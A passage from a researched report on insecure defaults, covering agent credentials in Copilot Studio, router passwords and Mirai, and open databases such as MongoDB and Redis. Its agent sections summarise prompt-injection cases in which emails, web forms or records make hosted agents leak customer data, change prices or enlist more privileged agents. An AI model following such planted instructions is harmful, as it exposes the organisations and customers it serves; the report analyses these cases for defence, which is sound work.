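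A shared account can be the safer choice. Pentyala gives the example of a registration agent that adds a record to a database for users who have no permissions there. With end user credentials, the organisation would have to give each of those users write access to the database, which is more access than they need to fill in one form.

*Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* (Reshmee) explains that an agent started by an incoming email needs a stored login because nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft has since narrowed this problem for agents that serve several people. *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* (cloudscout.one) describes a feature, announced for June 2025, that lets each user supply their own credentials for the event that starts the agent.

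These are good arguments for a shared account with narrow permissions, but much weaker ones for the maker's personal login, which usually gives access to far more than the agent needs. Reshmee compares the maker's connection to a service account, which belongs to a program and has only the permissions needed for that program's job, and advises limiting such agents to well-defined, non-sensitive tasks. A careful maker could connect the agent through a service account, but an office manager would first have to know that such accounts exist and then persuade whoever runs the bookkeeping system to create one. Copilot Studio labels both personal logins and service accounts "maker-provided credentials", and its scan gives the same warning for a weather lookup as for payroll, so makers may learn to click through the warning.

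### The control that administrators can switch on

An organisation that doesn't want to leave this choice to its makers can forbid maker credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, makers can choose either option by default, and an administrator has to go into a separate admin centre to remove one.

Microsoft took more than a year to bring this control to general release. Its announcements for the Build conference in May 2025 included a preview of a feature of this kind, "Enforced end-user authentication" (Microsoft, 2025). In a customer notice reproduced by the IT firm itelio, Microsoft then promised a preview in early August and general release that fall. Its release plan dates the preview to 3 September. Handsontek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of another notice, gave 19 September 2025 for general release, and a further notice at itelio gave 30 October. In July 2026, Microsoft's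 public roadmap still listed the feature as "In development", with August 2026 as the new date (Microsoft, 2026). The latest notice, also at itelio, gives 25 August 2026.

Every notice that gives the control's default setting lists it as off. Microsoft has a reason for this. As soon as an administrator turns the control on, all existing agents in that part of the organisation switch to end user credentials, and those that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. Turning it on for every customer at once would have stopped a great many working agents. That argument is weaker for a newly created environment (Microsoft's term for a separate workspace with its own rules), which has no agents to break. It also depends on the customer having an administrator who follows these notices, and at a twelve-person firm that person is probably the office manager.

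According to a notice at itelio, Copilot Studio would begin in July 2026 to check for credential oversharing as makers design, publish and share agents, and Microsoft (2026) planned general release for September. The older scan warns makers but lets them continue. Microsoft describes the new checks as preventing makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as a maker's credentials that were never meant for reuse. If the checks work as described, a maker could keep a personal login in a personal agent and would meet resistance only when sharing it with others, which is when the harm begins.

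Administrators can also control how users sign in to agents. In June 2026 Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* introduced a strict option that permits only Microsoft's built-in sign-in. Under a looser option, a stranger who opens the chat can't use the agent but can see the maker's greeting, which might reveal information. The strict option also applies to agents already published, and those that don't comply stop answering until their makers change them.

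### Hijacks by email and web form

Security researchers have shown several times that outsiders can turn hosted agents against the organisations that run them. In one case, the security firm Zenity made a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had shown in a video. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity attacked the replica by email, without anyone at the receiving end having to click on anything. The agent answered any message that reached its inbox. Zenity first got it to reveal the names of its files and tools, then sent another email that made it return the contents of a customer-support file. A further email made it look up customer accounts in Salesforce, a widely used sales database, and send back dozens of complete records.

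An agent triggered by an email has no user to sign in, so the replica must have reached Salesforce through a connection its builders had set up in advance. The attacker gained that connection's access even though the Salesforce login worked as intended.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Customers did not have to install anything, which is an advantage of hosted services over Langflow and similar tools. However, Sharbat found that the fix seemed to be mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions, and he argues that attackers can always find another wording. He also blames the configuration, saying the agent should have accepted mail only from listed addresses. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in both conclusions, but the advice about addresses is easy to follow.

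A customer can also be the attacker. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, published by the security firm Tenable in December 2025, describes a travel-booking agent that the firm's researchers built without code and loaded with invented customers. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the researchers used prompts to get past the agent's identity checks, obtained other customers' records, including credit-card details, and changed the price of a trip to $0. Nobody had to plant anything, because the agent's permissions covered every customer's booking and only its judgement kept one customer out of another's records.

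Restricting who can message an agent doesn't help when its purpose is to hear from strangers. In April 2026 the firm Capsule Security disclosed attacks through web forms on both Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the Agentforce attack used a public form where prospective customers leave their details. An attacker typed instructions into the form, and the agent followed them and emailed out data about other prospects. The Copilot Studio attack started from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and sent customer data to the attacker's address. Microsoft assigned the Copilot Studio flaw a public number, and its official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies it as command injection, a category that software makers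 have treated as their own responsibility for decades. Claw Times reports that Microsoft corrected the flaw in January 2026, but that Capsule found the correction did not fully stop data from leaking. This report is second-hand, though it fits what Sharbat had predicted about filters.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a Salesforce vulnerability that could be exploited through the same kind of public form. Security Buzz's *Salesforce Vulnerability Chain Exposes AI Agent Risks* reports that it scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses to which its agents could send output. The attack that Capsule demonstrated seven months later sent the data out by email instead. According to TechTarget, Salesforce fixed that flaw but stressed that customers could configure agents to ask a person first, and critics replied that an agent that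 has to ask isn't autonomous. Claw Times reports that Salesforce also made such confirmation the default for email actions. If so, Salesforce first left the setting to customers and then changed it for everybody, which concedes a good part of the argument for secure defaults.

### When the vendor says it is by design

By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents could find and enlist one another. The security firm AppOmni showed that a user with few rights could write instructions into a record and wait for a more senior colleague to have an agent process it. That agent could then recruit a more powerful one, which read or changed other records with the colleague's permissions. In November 2025, ServiceNow responded that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. These agents ran with the access of whoever was using them. Copilot Studio treats that arrangement as the safe choice,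 but it did not protect the senior colleague.

Microsoft had given the same answer four years earlier about Power Apps portals, a low-code product with no AI that let people without programming skills build public websites on top of an organisation's data. A maker could publish a list from the database as a feed, a web address from which other programs fetch the data. A separate setting, table permissions, controlled who could read which rows, and it was off by default for these feeds. Unless the maker found it and turned it on, anyone who knew the address could download the list without logging in. Microsoft's documentation warned about this.

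UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Five days later Microsoft closed the case after determining that the behaviour was by design. UpGuard then spent much of the summer contacting the affected organisations itself. The findings it published in August identified 47 of them, including American Airlines, Ford and several US public bodies, with about 38 million exposed records between them. These included records of Covid-19 contact tracing and vaccination appointments, and job applicants' social security numbers. Strangers could have downloaded the records, but UpGuard did not show that criminals had done so.

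Microsoft was also on the list. Its exposed data included about 332,000 email addresses and employee numbers connected with its payroll service. Since Microsoft's own staff got the setting wrong, it is hard to blame makers for misreading it.

Microsoft then changed its position. It released a tool that checks existing portals for lists open to anonymous visitors, and it turned table permissions on by default in new portals. UpGuard argued that when so many users make the same mistake, it is better to change the product than to blame them for misconfiguring it. Nothing in the software had been broken, and the documentation had included the warning all along, but between June and August Microsoft learned how many customers had left the default setting unchanged.

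## What did insecure home routers show about who should fix a default?

Microsoft runs Power Apps itself, so it could change the default for every new portal. A router manufacturer has less control, because after the sale the router sits in a home with its factory settings, and the manufacturer often doesn't know whose home. For years, many routers, and the cameras and video recorders connected to them, shipped with a password that was the same on every unit. Some had no wireless password. German judges first expected owners to fix this, American regulators took action against the manufacturers, and legislators eventually wrote rules about the password itself.

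### Why every unit had the same password

A home router's wireless key lets a phone or laptop join the network, and its administrator password lets someone change the router's settings. Until about 2016, every unit of a model commonly had the same administrator password. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, the Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS set both the username and the password to "admin" on every router and let customers keep them.

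Manufacturers save money by giving every router the same default password. They can load the same software onto every unit and print one manual, and their helpline staff can give every caller the same answer. With individual passwords, the factory has to write a different value into each unit and attach a matching label, which some customers will lose. A router with an open wireless network also produces fewer complaints, because any laptop connects the first time.

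Owners had little reason to change the default settings. The internet worked, and changing the administrator password meant typing a string of numbers into a browser and finding the right menu. Many cameras and recorders have no screen or keyboard. Owners would also have had to know that the device accepted logins from outside the home, which they would not have learned from ordinary use. If a stranger got in, the harm might well fall on somebody else.

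### What Mirai did with 62 logins

In August 2016 a self-spreading program called Mirai began to take over such devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how it worked from several kinds of internet monitoring and from its source code, which appeared on a hackers' forum that September.

An infected device picked internet addresses more or less at random and tried to connect to each by Telnet, an old service for typing commands on a distant machine. If something answered, the device tried ten logins drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. When one worked, it sent the address and login to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in, checked the type of machine and installed a suitable copy of Mirai. The new device started scanning too, and Mirai spread this way without the attackers needing to find a bug.

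Some of the passwords on the list were obvious, such as "admin" and "12345". Others were odd strings such as "xc3511", which opened a Chinese make of video recorder. Nobody would guess that string, but anyone who finds it on one recorder can open every other recorder of the same make. Manufacturers had some warning of this before Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues mention BASHLITE, a program that relied on six usernames and 14 passwords, and the Carna botnet, which somebody built by using default logins to get into 420,000 devices.

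Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute and about 64,500 in its first 20 hours, then held fairly steady at 200,000 to 300,000. That range is a fairer measure of what factory logins alone made possible than the usually quoted peak of 600,000, at the end of November 2016. By then, other criminals had adapted the published code and added an attack on a flaw in the remote-management system of certain routers, which let them run commands without a password.

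The attackers used the devices as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one person's control, to knock websites and networks offline by flooding them with traffic. On 21 September 2016, a flood of 623 gigabits per second hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's blog about computer crime. The site had seen 269 attacks in four years, and this one was 35 times the average size. A month later, attackers hit Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites by name, and disrupted sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The researchers think the real target was probably online gaming and the other disruption was incidental. They caution that other machines may have taken part in the Dyn attack, because only 71% of the addresses matched known Mirai devices, compared with 96% in the Krebs attack.

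Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, researchers counted 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 victims. Half of the victims were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had over 40% of the infected devices. The owner of an insecure camera and the owner of a website it attacked were usually strangers in different countries, and the camera's owner may never have known anything was wrong. The researchers estimated that most infected devices sent under 250 bytes a second when they weren't attacking anyone. They regard that estimate as too low, but no household would notice even several times as much traffic. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

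### Germany began with the owner

Six years before Mirai, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on whether the owner of a wireless network is responsible for what a stranger does with it. A company that marketed music rights had sued a man after somebody used his connection to share a song while he was on holiday. The court accepted that he had not shared it himself, so he owed no damages, but the company was entitled to an injunction against him because he had not secured his network properly (Schweda, *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable*, 2010). An owner in this position could be charged up to €100, according to AP's *German court orders wireless passwords for all* (2010).

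The man's network had a 16-digit password and encryption that the court considered adequate for September 2006, when the song was shared. His mistake was keeping the manufacturer's password. The judges thought that a private person could be expected to check this, if only to protect their own data. They expected owners to take the measures that were normal for a household at the time of purchase, including choosing a personal password, but not to keep up with the latest technology.

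The same court decided a very similar case the other way in November 2016. An unknown intruder had used somebody's wireless network to offer the film *The Expendables 2* for download. This owner, too, had left a 16-digit factory key unchanged. Greenberg Traurig (2017), a law firm, reports that the court found no breach of duty, because the key was individual to that router and the encryption met the market standard when the owner bought it. Owners only had to check at installation that the router had the security customary for private users.

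The 2016 rule is better because the manufacturer knows whether other routers have the same key, while an owner looking at a 16-digit key on a label cannot easily tell. The 2010 ruling required owners to replace the factory key even though it might have been good. Under the 2016 ruling, owners could rely on a good default, and whether it was careless to keep the factory key depended largely on what the manufacturer had done.

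Starting with the owner makes some sense when the owner can be found. The rights holder could trace an internet address to a household in Germany, whereas the manufacturer might be in another country and not know who used its products. But Antonakakis and colleagues point out that cameras and recorders carry no public sign of who owns them, and that there is no established way to reach those people. Even if there were, an American website could hardly sue tens of thousands of households in Colombia.

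German law later moved further away from holding the owner responsible. In its 2016 McFadden ruling, the European Court of Justice held that Wi-Fi providers were not liable for other people's infringements so long as courts could order them to prevent repeats. A 2017 German statute relieved Wi-Fi operators of liability. According to TorrentFreak (2018), the Federal Court of Justice upheld the statute in 2018 but allowed rights holders to seek blocks on file-sharing services or whole websites.

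That 2018 judgment also dealt with claims under the old law. In the German text published by Omnilex (2018), a business that offered Wi-Fi had to pay a rights holder's warning costs only if somebody had already told it that people were sharing files illegally over its connection. The earlier notice didn't have to concern the same song or film. This approach is easy to defend, because a business can reasonably plead ignorance until somebody warns it. By this reasoning, Microsoft's excuse for its open portals was weaker after UpGuard's report.

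### The American regulator went after manufacturers

The FTC can act against a company whose conduct towards consumers is deceptive or unfair. It used this power against TRENDnet, which sold video cameras, and then against ASUS and D-Link, which made routers.

The FTC had strong grounds to act against ASUS. Besides the shared "admin" login, its routers had a feature that turned a plugged-in hard drive into private online storage, which ASUS advertised as a safe way to reach one's files. The FTC alleged that the feature had serious security flaws. According to *FTC Settles with Computer Hardware Provider Over Allegedly Flawed Router and Cloud*, the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the February 2016 settlement, ASUS had heard about the weaknesses repeatedly and had been slow to get fixes to customers. Attackers got into more than 12,900 routers and the storage attached to them.

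D-Link contested the FTC's complaint of January 2017, which accused it of claiming that its routers and cameras were secure while leaving well-known weaknesses in them. These included the password "guest" and a login for its phone app that was stored in readable text.

In September 2017 Judge James Donato, in a federal court in California, dismissed three of the six counts in the FTC's case against D-Link. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* explains that two failed because the FTC had not been specific enough about which statements misled customers. The third alleged unfairness, which by statute requires a practice that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. JD Supra reports that the FTC had not identified any loss of money or any incident in which someone accessed a customer's sensitive data, and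 that alleging D-Link had put people at risk was not enough.

That result is strange to read beside the Mirai study. Some of the infected devices answered over FTP, an old file-transfer system, and 37.9% of those answers identified D-Link equipment. (The count is rough, since a device whose address changed could appear more than once.) So there had been incidents, but they fit this legal test poorly. Mirai's operators wanted the devices' internet connections, not the owners' files, and most of the people harmed were not D-Link's customers. A test based on stolen customer data will miss most of the harm that a botnet does.

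According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, Judge Donato suggested that the FTC could instead tie its claim to what D-Link had told buyers, in which case buying a device that was not reasonably secure would probably come close to a substantial injury. The three remaining counts, all about misleading statements, went ahead, and the parties settled in July 2019. D-Link agreed to a comprehensive software security program that included planning for attacks, testing before release, automatic updates and a channel for outside researchers to report flaws. D-Link Systems (2019) stressed that the order did not find it liable.

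These cases made the companies involved change their practices, but slowly and one company at a time. They also rested mainly on advertising. The FTC pursued D-Link because it had promised security, and would have had a much weaker case against a manufacturer that promised nothing. That is a troubling precedent for agent platforms, because Langflow's documentation warned operators about automatic login, which would make deception hard to prove.

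### Legislators wrote rules about the password

California acted first, with a law on connected devices that took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires manufacturers to give each device reasonable security features. For a device that people can log in to from outside the local network, a manufacturer meets the requirement if each unit has its own preset password or if the device makes the user create a new login before first use. This is a safe harbour and does not ban other approaches, but its effect on a shared "admin" password is much the same as a ban. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, and it does not make manufacturers responsible for unaffiliated third-party software that a user decides to add.

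Since 29 April 2024, UK law has required passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network to be unique to each unit or chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't number passwords sequentially from one unit to the next, or derive them from serial numbers in a way that an attacker could reproduce. They must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and say how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Importers and shops have duties too, so someone within reach of British law is responsible even when the manufacturer is abroad.

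Neither law goes into much technical detail. That detail comes from standards, above all ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer device security that the standards body ETSI published in 2020. It has the same rule on passwords, except that a device may ship with a shared password, which must not remain in use after set-up. It also says that manufacturers should switch off network services the device doesn't need, and that set-up should require as few decisions from the user as possible. Either of the first two requirements would have made it harder for Mirai to spread. A camera with Telnet switched off, for example, has no remote login for an attacker to guess, even if its password is weak.

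Since 1 August 2025, the European Union's rules for radio equipment, which cover nearly anything with Wi-Fi that connects to the internet, have required manufacturers to protect networks, personal data and payments. The legal text doesn't mention passwords, but the European Commission addressed them in January 2025 when it approved EN 18031, the set of standards manufacturers normally follow to show that they comply. Under a reservation the Commission added, a manufacturer whose product lets the user go without a password can't rely on the standards for that point and must bring in an independent assessor.

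This reservation covers users who decline the safe option, a problem the other rules don't address. The Commission allowed manufacturers to offer that choice but made it more expensive for them to do so.

All three sets of rules apply to physical products, so they don't cover a program like Langflow that an operator downloads. The EU's later Cyber Resilience Act also covers software.

### What brought the infections down

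Mirai was in retreat well before any of these laws took effect. By late February 2017 the number of infected devices had dropped to about 100,000. Antonakakis and colleagues compared networks between 21 September 2016 and the end of that February to see where the fall had happened:

| Network | Fewer infected devices | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Telefónica Colombia | 38,589 | −98.5% |
| VNPT (Vietnam) | 16,791 | −90.2% |
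| Claro (Brazil) | 14,150 | −80.2% |

Falls this steep in a few networks suggest that the internet providers stepped in, since it's very unlikely that nearly every affected household in Colombia changed its camera's password in the same five months. Deutsche Telekom could go further when the November wave hit its customers' routers. It sent the routers corrected software through its automatic update system, and customers had to do little or nothing.

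So internet providers did the most in the short run, though the courts and the FTC had barely considered them. A provider can see the traffic and block a service such as Telnet for all its customers at once. But blocking leaves the weakness in place, so a camera with the password "admin" still has that password when its owner switches providers.

That makes it hard to say how much the password laws have achieved. They apply to new products, and a camera bought in 2015 may still be in use. Researchers also can't easily count the devices that still have a factory password. An internet scan shows which devices respond, but the only sure test of a password is to log in, and logging in to a stranger's camera is a crime in many countries. One of the few direct counts, the Carna botnet's 420,000 devices, was made by breaking into them.

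### How far the comparison carries to agent platforms

Like a router owner, the office manager from the invoice example did not choose the default and would not recognise a bad one. The German court's 2016 approach would also suit makers like the manager. If the platform's settings met the ordinary standard when the manager installed it, keeping them should not count as carelessness.

Insecure agent servers can also harm strangers, as insecure routers did. When attackers took over VulnCheck's decoy copies of Langflow, they used one to look for further targets, much as Mirai did. The operator's customers and suppliers can also lose data or money without ever having heard of the platform. Operators have a stronger reason to care than camera owners did, because a hijacked agent server exposes their own passwords and accounts, while a hijacked camera did its owner almost no harm. But the number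 of open Langflow servers in 2026 suggests that this has little effect on operators who don't know there is a problem.

The router rules apply almost unchanged to the login for the platform itself. Langflow's old default login was a shared factory password of the kind on Mirai's list, and version 1.13 does what the second option in California's law describes. Older copies, like old cameras, may keep the old setting. The operator of a hosted platform, like Deutsche Telekom, can correct everybody's copy at once.

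The comparison with routers fails for defaults other than the login. Router buyers all want much the same thing, and none of them needs the same password as their neighbour. To remove the shared password, the manufacturer prints a unique one on each router's label, and the customer takes a minute to enter it. Camera owners had no use for Telnet, so Antonakakis and colleagues could recommend that devices refuse outside connections by default.

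The office manager does have a use for the shell, the browser and the stored login. A platform builder could ship all three switched off, but the manager would soon switch them on, and the default would then offer no further protection. Safety would depend on narrower settings, such as which folders the shell can reach and what the stored login may change. A router manufacturer knows what its product is for, but a platform builder doesn't know whether a given agent will read strangers' email or only tidy the manager's own files, and those uses need different settings.

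A strong password doesn't help against prompt injection. Mirai infected devices through a route that their owners never used and could have closed, but a planted instruction arrives in a mailbox that the firm needs.

The rules for routers are also unusually easy to check, because an inspector can buy two units of the same model and compare the labels. Checking whether an agent asks for approval at the right moments is harder, because those moments depend on what the agent does.

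## What did open databases show about changing a default?

Database software resembles a self-hosted agent platform more than a router does. An operator downloads it, installs it on a server and fills it with valuable data, often without the builder ever learning that the copy exists. For years, several popular databases accepted commands by default from anyone who could connect to them. Their builders have since changed those defaults, most of them long enough ago for researchers to observe the effects.

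### Why an open database once seemed reasonable

A computer on a network usually has more than one address. Only programs on the same machine can use its loopback address, while other addresses can be reached from the office network or the whole internet. A server program listens on some or all of these addresses, meaning it accepts connections there. MongoDB, Redis and similar databases used to listen on all of them by default and didn't require a password.

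If a firm runs its website and database on separate machines in the same locked room, the website can't reach a database that listens only on its loopback address until somebody changes the setting. If a firewall keeps outsiders off the network, a password guards mainly against threats from inside the firm. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, calls the open default bad practice in such a data centre but not necessarily a significant risk. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and blogs as antirez, argued in November 2015 that 99.99% of Redis use took place in protected settings and that adding complexity for the remaining 0.01% wasn't worth it. He conceded in the same post that many Redis servers were on the internet by accident.

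Cloud computing had weakened the old assumption, because a rented machine often has a public address and the customer decides what its firewall lets through. In 2018 antirez wrote that people typically rented a machine, installed Redis, found that they couldn't connect to it from elsewhere and opened it to everyone. Builders could have copied safer defaults from MySQL and PostgreSQL, two older databases that already listened only locally and had some form of login.

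### MongoDB took almost six years

In February 2012 the developer Roman Shtylman reported MongoDB's open default as a problem. According to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a July 2015 post by John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan, a safer configuration file appeared in the project's code in September 2013, but MongoDB kept distributing versions without it, and the change took more than two years from the original report. Matherly found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers that anyone could open, holding 595.2 terabytes of data. Other counts from 2015 were higher. *SoK* (2016), an academic review of protocol design, gives more than 40,000 for February, and SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reports that the Swiss firm BinaryEdge found more than 39,000 by August.

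Matherly expected the new default to solve the problem gradually. When he looked again that December, for Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, the number of open databases had risen to at least 35,000, and the most common version was a recent one. He suspected that people had upgraded but kept their old configuration files. Another possible reason is that, according to MongoDB's documentation, only the company's official packages for the main families of Linux listened locally by default from version 2.6 to 3.4, so anyone who installed the software another way still got the open default.

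Around the end of 2016, attackers began connecting to these servers, deleting the data and leaving notes that demanded bitcoin for its return. They hit more than 33,000 MongoDB databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. In January 2017, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet and found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom, according to its report *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017). It also found that attackers had hit 58% of about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers and 10% of about 4,500 CouchDB servers.

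The attackers needed no bug or malicious software, because the database accepted a delete command from anyone. In 2024, van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues put decoy MySQL databases on the internet with an empty administrator password (*All your (data)base are belong to us*, 2025). Attackers arrived after 14 hours on average. They copied the first ten rows of each table, or nothing, and then deleted everything. Paying them probably achieved little, because they had almost nothing to give back.

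A second wave of attacks on MongoDB databases came in September 2017. Two months later, The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) reported that the next version would listen only on the local machine unless the operator turned networking on. The change affected firms that kept the application and the database on different machines, or spread one database over several. MongoDB told developers not to worry, since one new option would let the database accept outside connections again. Version 3.6 still didn't require a password. Davi Ottenheimer, writing for the company, quotes its chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, as saying "we can't help you at that point" about operators who turn on networking without a password.

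### How the others changed course

The table gives a date by which a warning was public, though there may have been earlier warnings. Redis and memcached hold data in memory for quick access, and Elasticsearch searches large collections of records. Amazon S3 is a hosted service for storing files.

| Product | Warning public by | Safer default | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | February 2012 | Late 2017 (some packages from 2014) | Connections from other machines |
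| Redis | July 2015 | 2016 | Outside connections to servers with no password |
| memcached | August 2015 | February 2018 | Programs that used UDP, an older way of connecting |
| CouchDB | December 2015 | February 2020 | Starting the server without an administrator account |
| Elasticsearch | August 2015 | February 2022 | Connections without a password or encryption |
| Amazon S3 | 2013 | April 2023 | Scripts that made new storage public |

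Redis changed soonest, partly because its creator, antirez, felt responsible. In his 2015 post, he had published an attack on Redis to show how exposed it was, and other people then used it to break into servers. He considered making Redis listen only locally, but expected operators to delete the line that blocked them, leaving their servers exposed again. Redis 3.2 therefore added a feature called protected mode. The server still listens on every address, but if the operator has set neither a password nor a specific address, it answers outsiders with an error message that explains why the connection failed, lists ways to fix it and warns against exposing the server to the internet.

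The memcached developers switched off UDP by default within days of attackers using their software against third parties. In February 2018 attackers sent small requests with a forged return address to open memcached servers, which sent far larger replies to the victim. This worked because UDP doesn't verify the sender. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-1000115* cites reports of replies 50,000 times the size of the request. A developer quoted on the network engineers' mailing list NANOG (2018) explained that UDP had been useful ten years earlier, when ordinary connections had relatively high overhead, but that few people seemed to use it any longer. Switching it off therefore caused users little disruption. But memcached still listened on every address by default, and BinaryEdge had counted 118,000 open memcached servers in 2015. Böck (2018), in *memcached UDP amplification attacks*, argued that the default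 should also have been to listen only locally, as it already was in the Ubuntu and Debian packages.

Elasticsearch took longer to change its default than any other self-hosted product in the table. One reason may have been that its builder, Elastic, charged extra for password protection until 2019. CouchDB had treated every visitor to a new installation as an administrator, much as Langflow did, and its developers also ended this by preventing the server from starting without an account.

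Amazon's case was different because S3 storage had always been private by default, and customers were making it public by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a switch that blocks public access regardless of other settings. In 2023 it turned the switch on for new storage but did not change existing storage.

### Did the changes work?

Counts of open servers before and after each default change lead to contradictory conclusions. The 2015 figures below are BinaryEdge's; SiliconANGLE reported two of them, and SecurityWeek reported the Elasticsearch one.

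| Product | Open in August 2015 | Open later |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | More than 39,000 | About 3,100 (January 2026) |
| Redis | 35,330 | 39,405 (September 2022), about 60,000 (October 2025) |
| Elasticsearch | 8,990 | About 15,000 (October 2025) |

MongoDB has the best result. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, of which only about 1.5%, or roughly 3,000, were open. In January 2017, attackers had already broken into half of the MongoDB servers that Rapid7 found. Other recent counts of exposed servers are similar. Netlas (2025) found 4,334 servers that exposed administrative or test databases. A five-year census described by Paganini (2026), in *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases*, recorded 3,532 exposed MongoDB servers, all but seven with ransom notes. Morag found notes on only 46%, possibly because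 many servers in the census had been online longer.

The new default probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The ransom attacks must have driven many open servers offline, and MongoDB has sold a hosted version since 2016, which gave careless operators a safer option.

The number of open Redis servers has grown, and more installations do not fully explain it, because the share of servers that are open hasn't fallen either. That share was about 13% in Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020), 11% in Censys (2022), and 18% when calculated from the figures in Wiz's *RediShell* (October 2025). According to *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files*, an attacker's files listed 12,966 possible Redis targets, of which 2,342, also 18%, were marked as taking commands without a password.

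The company behind Redis has argued that protected mode worked. *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining* (Haber, 2020) compares a count of 9,916 open servers from about 2017 with one of just over 8,000 in 2020. But it also cites 17,443 for the year in between, and two years later Censys found almost five times the 2020 figure. Part of that gap is a difference in method, because Censys looked well beyond the usual Redis port. Differences this large between scans could make it hard to see whether the situation had improved or worsened.

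MongoDB and Redis may have diverged because attackers treated them differently. An operator whose MongoDB data has been deleted has to respond. On open Redis servers, attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, which can run for months while the database keeps working.

Comparing products in a single scan avoids some of these problems. In June 2021, Karl, Musch and colleagues searched the internet for 18 administrative tools that can run commands on a server (*No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, 2022). Jupyter Notebook, a browser-based tool for writing and running code, has required a password by default since December 2016, and 3.3% of the copies they found were open. Hadoop, which processes data on many machines, had never changed its open default, and 60% were open. Docker, which packages and runs software, was open on 74% of the servers running it.

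The contrast is smaller between tools that do similar jobs. Zeppelin, another code notebook, ships without a login, yet only 7.9% of its copies were open. Jenkins, which builds and tests software, changed its default in 2016, and 3.3% of its servers were open, compared with 6.1% for GoCD, a rival that had not changed its default. In both pairs, the tool with the secure default had roughly half the rate of open servers, a useful difference but much smaller than the Hadoop figure suggests.

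The versions in use are more informative than the percentages. Open copies of Hadoop were spread fairly evenly over old and new releases, so new open copies were still appearing. Open copies of Jupyter Notebook were mostly old, many from shortly after its default changed, when users who had lost access looked for a way back in. Jupyter's new default had reduced the number of new open servers, but the old ones remained.

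### How the old setting survives

The simplest reason servers stayed open after the default changed is that many still ran old versions. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that 89% of the Elasticsearch servers with ransom notes ran a version older than 8.0. In a sample taken about two and a half years after that release, only 7.6% of servers that showed a version number were on version 8. The true share is probably higher, because a server that requires a password normally hides its version, and about 4,900 of the 6,000 servers sampled showed none. Operators rarely update a server they have forgotten. Karl and colleagues monitored 4,221 open servers for four weeks, and at the end over half were still open and operators had updated only 101.

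People also copy instructions that remove the protection. After Jupyter Notebook began to ask for a password, a question about it on the programming help site Stack Overflow drew more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer begins, "The following is very unsafe, but you can remove the password completely". Someone in a hurry may skip the warning and follow the instructions. People copy configuration files too, from one server to its replacement or from a tutorial with thousands of readers.

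Container images, such as Docker's, are harder to deal with because whoever builds one chooses the settings for everyone who downloads it. Censys found protected mode switched off in the official Redis image. The image's makers did this because a container has its own loopback address, so protected mode would have blocked every program outside the container. Wiz found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis as an image. On Docker Hub, a public library of images, Morag found 763 that start MongoDB listening on every address, including two with more than 15,000 downloads each. Such an image is safe until the operator connects it to a public address, which takes one short option in the start command.

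Linux distributions can also undo a change to a default. Böck (2018) reported that after memcached turned UDP off by default, the start-up script in Gentoo, one such distribution, turned it back on.

Copied instructions and ready-made images weaken builders' common defence that an operator must have chosen to turn a protection off. Haber writes that the administrators of newer open Redis servers must have disabled protected mode deliberately, and Horowitz thought that a MongoDB operator would have to open the database consciously. But some of these operators only downloaded an image. Antirez heard of ready-made machines whose installation script removed protected mode because people found it annoying, and noted that other operators don't know they are running Redis because it came with another program. Of the 21,457 open servers in Censys's list of the ten most common Redis versions, almost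 three quarters ran a version that included protected mode, but nobody knows how many of their operators chose to turn it off.

### What carries over to agent platforms

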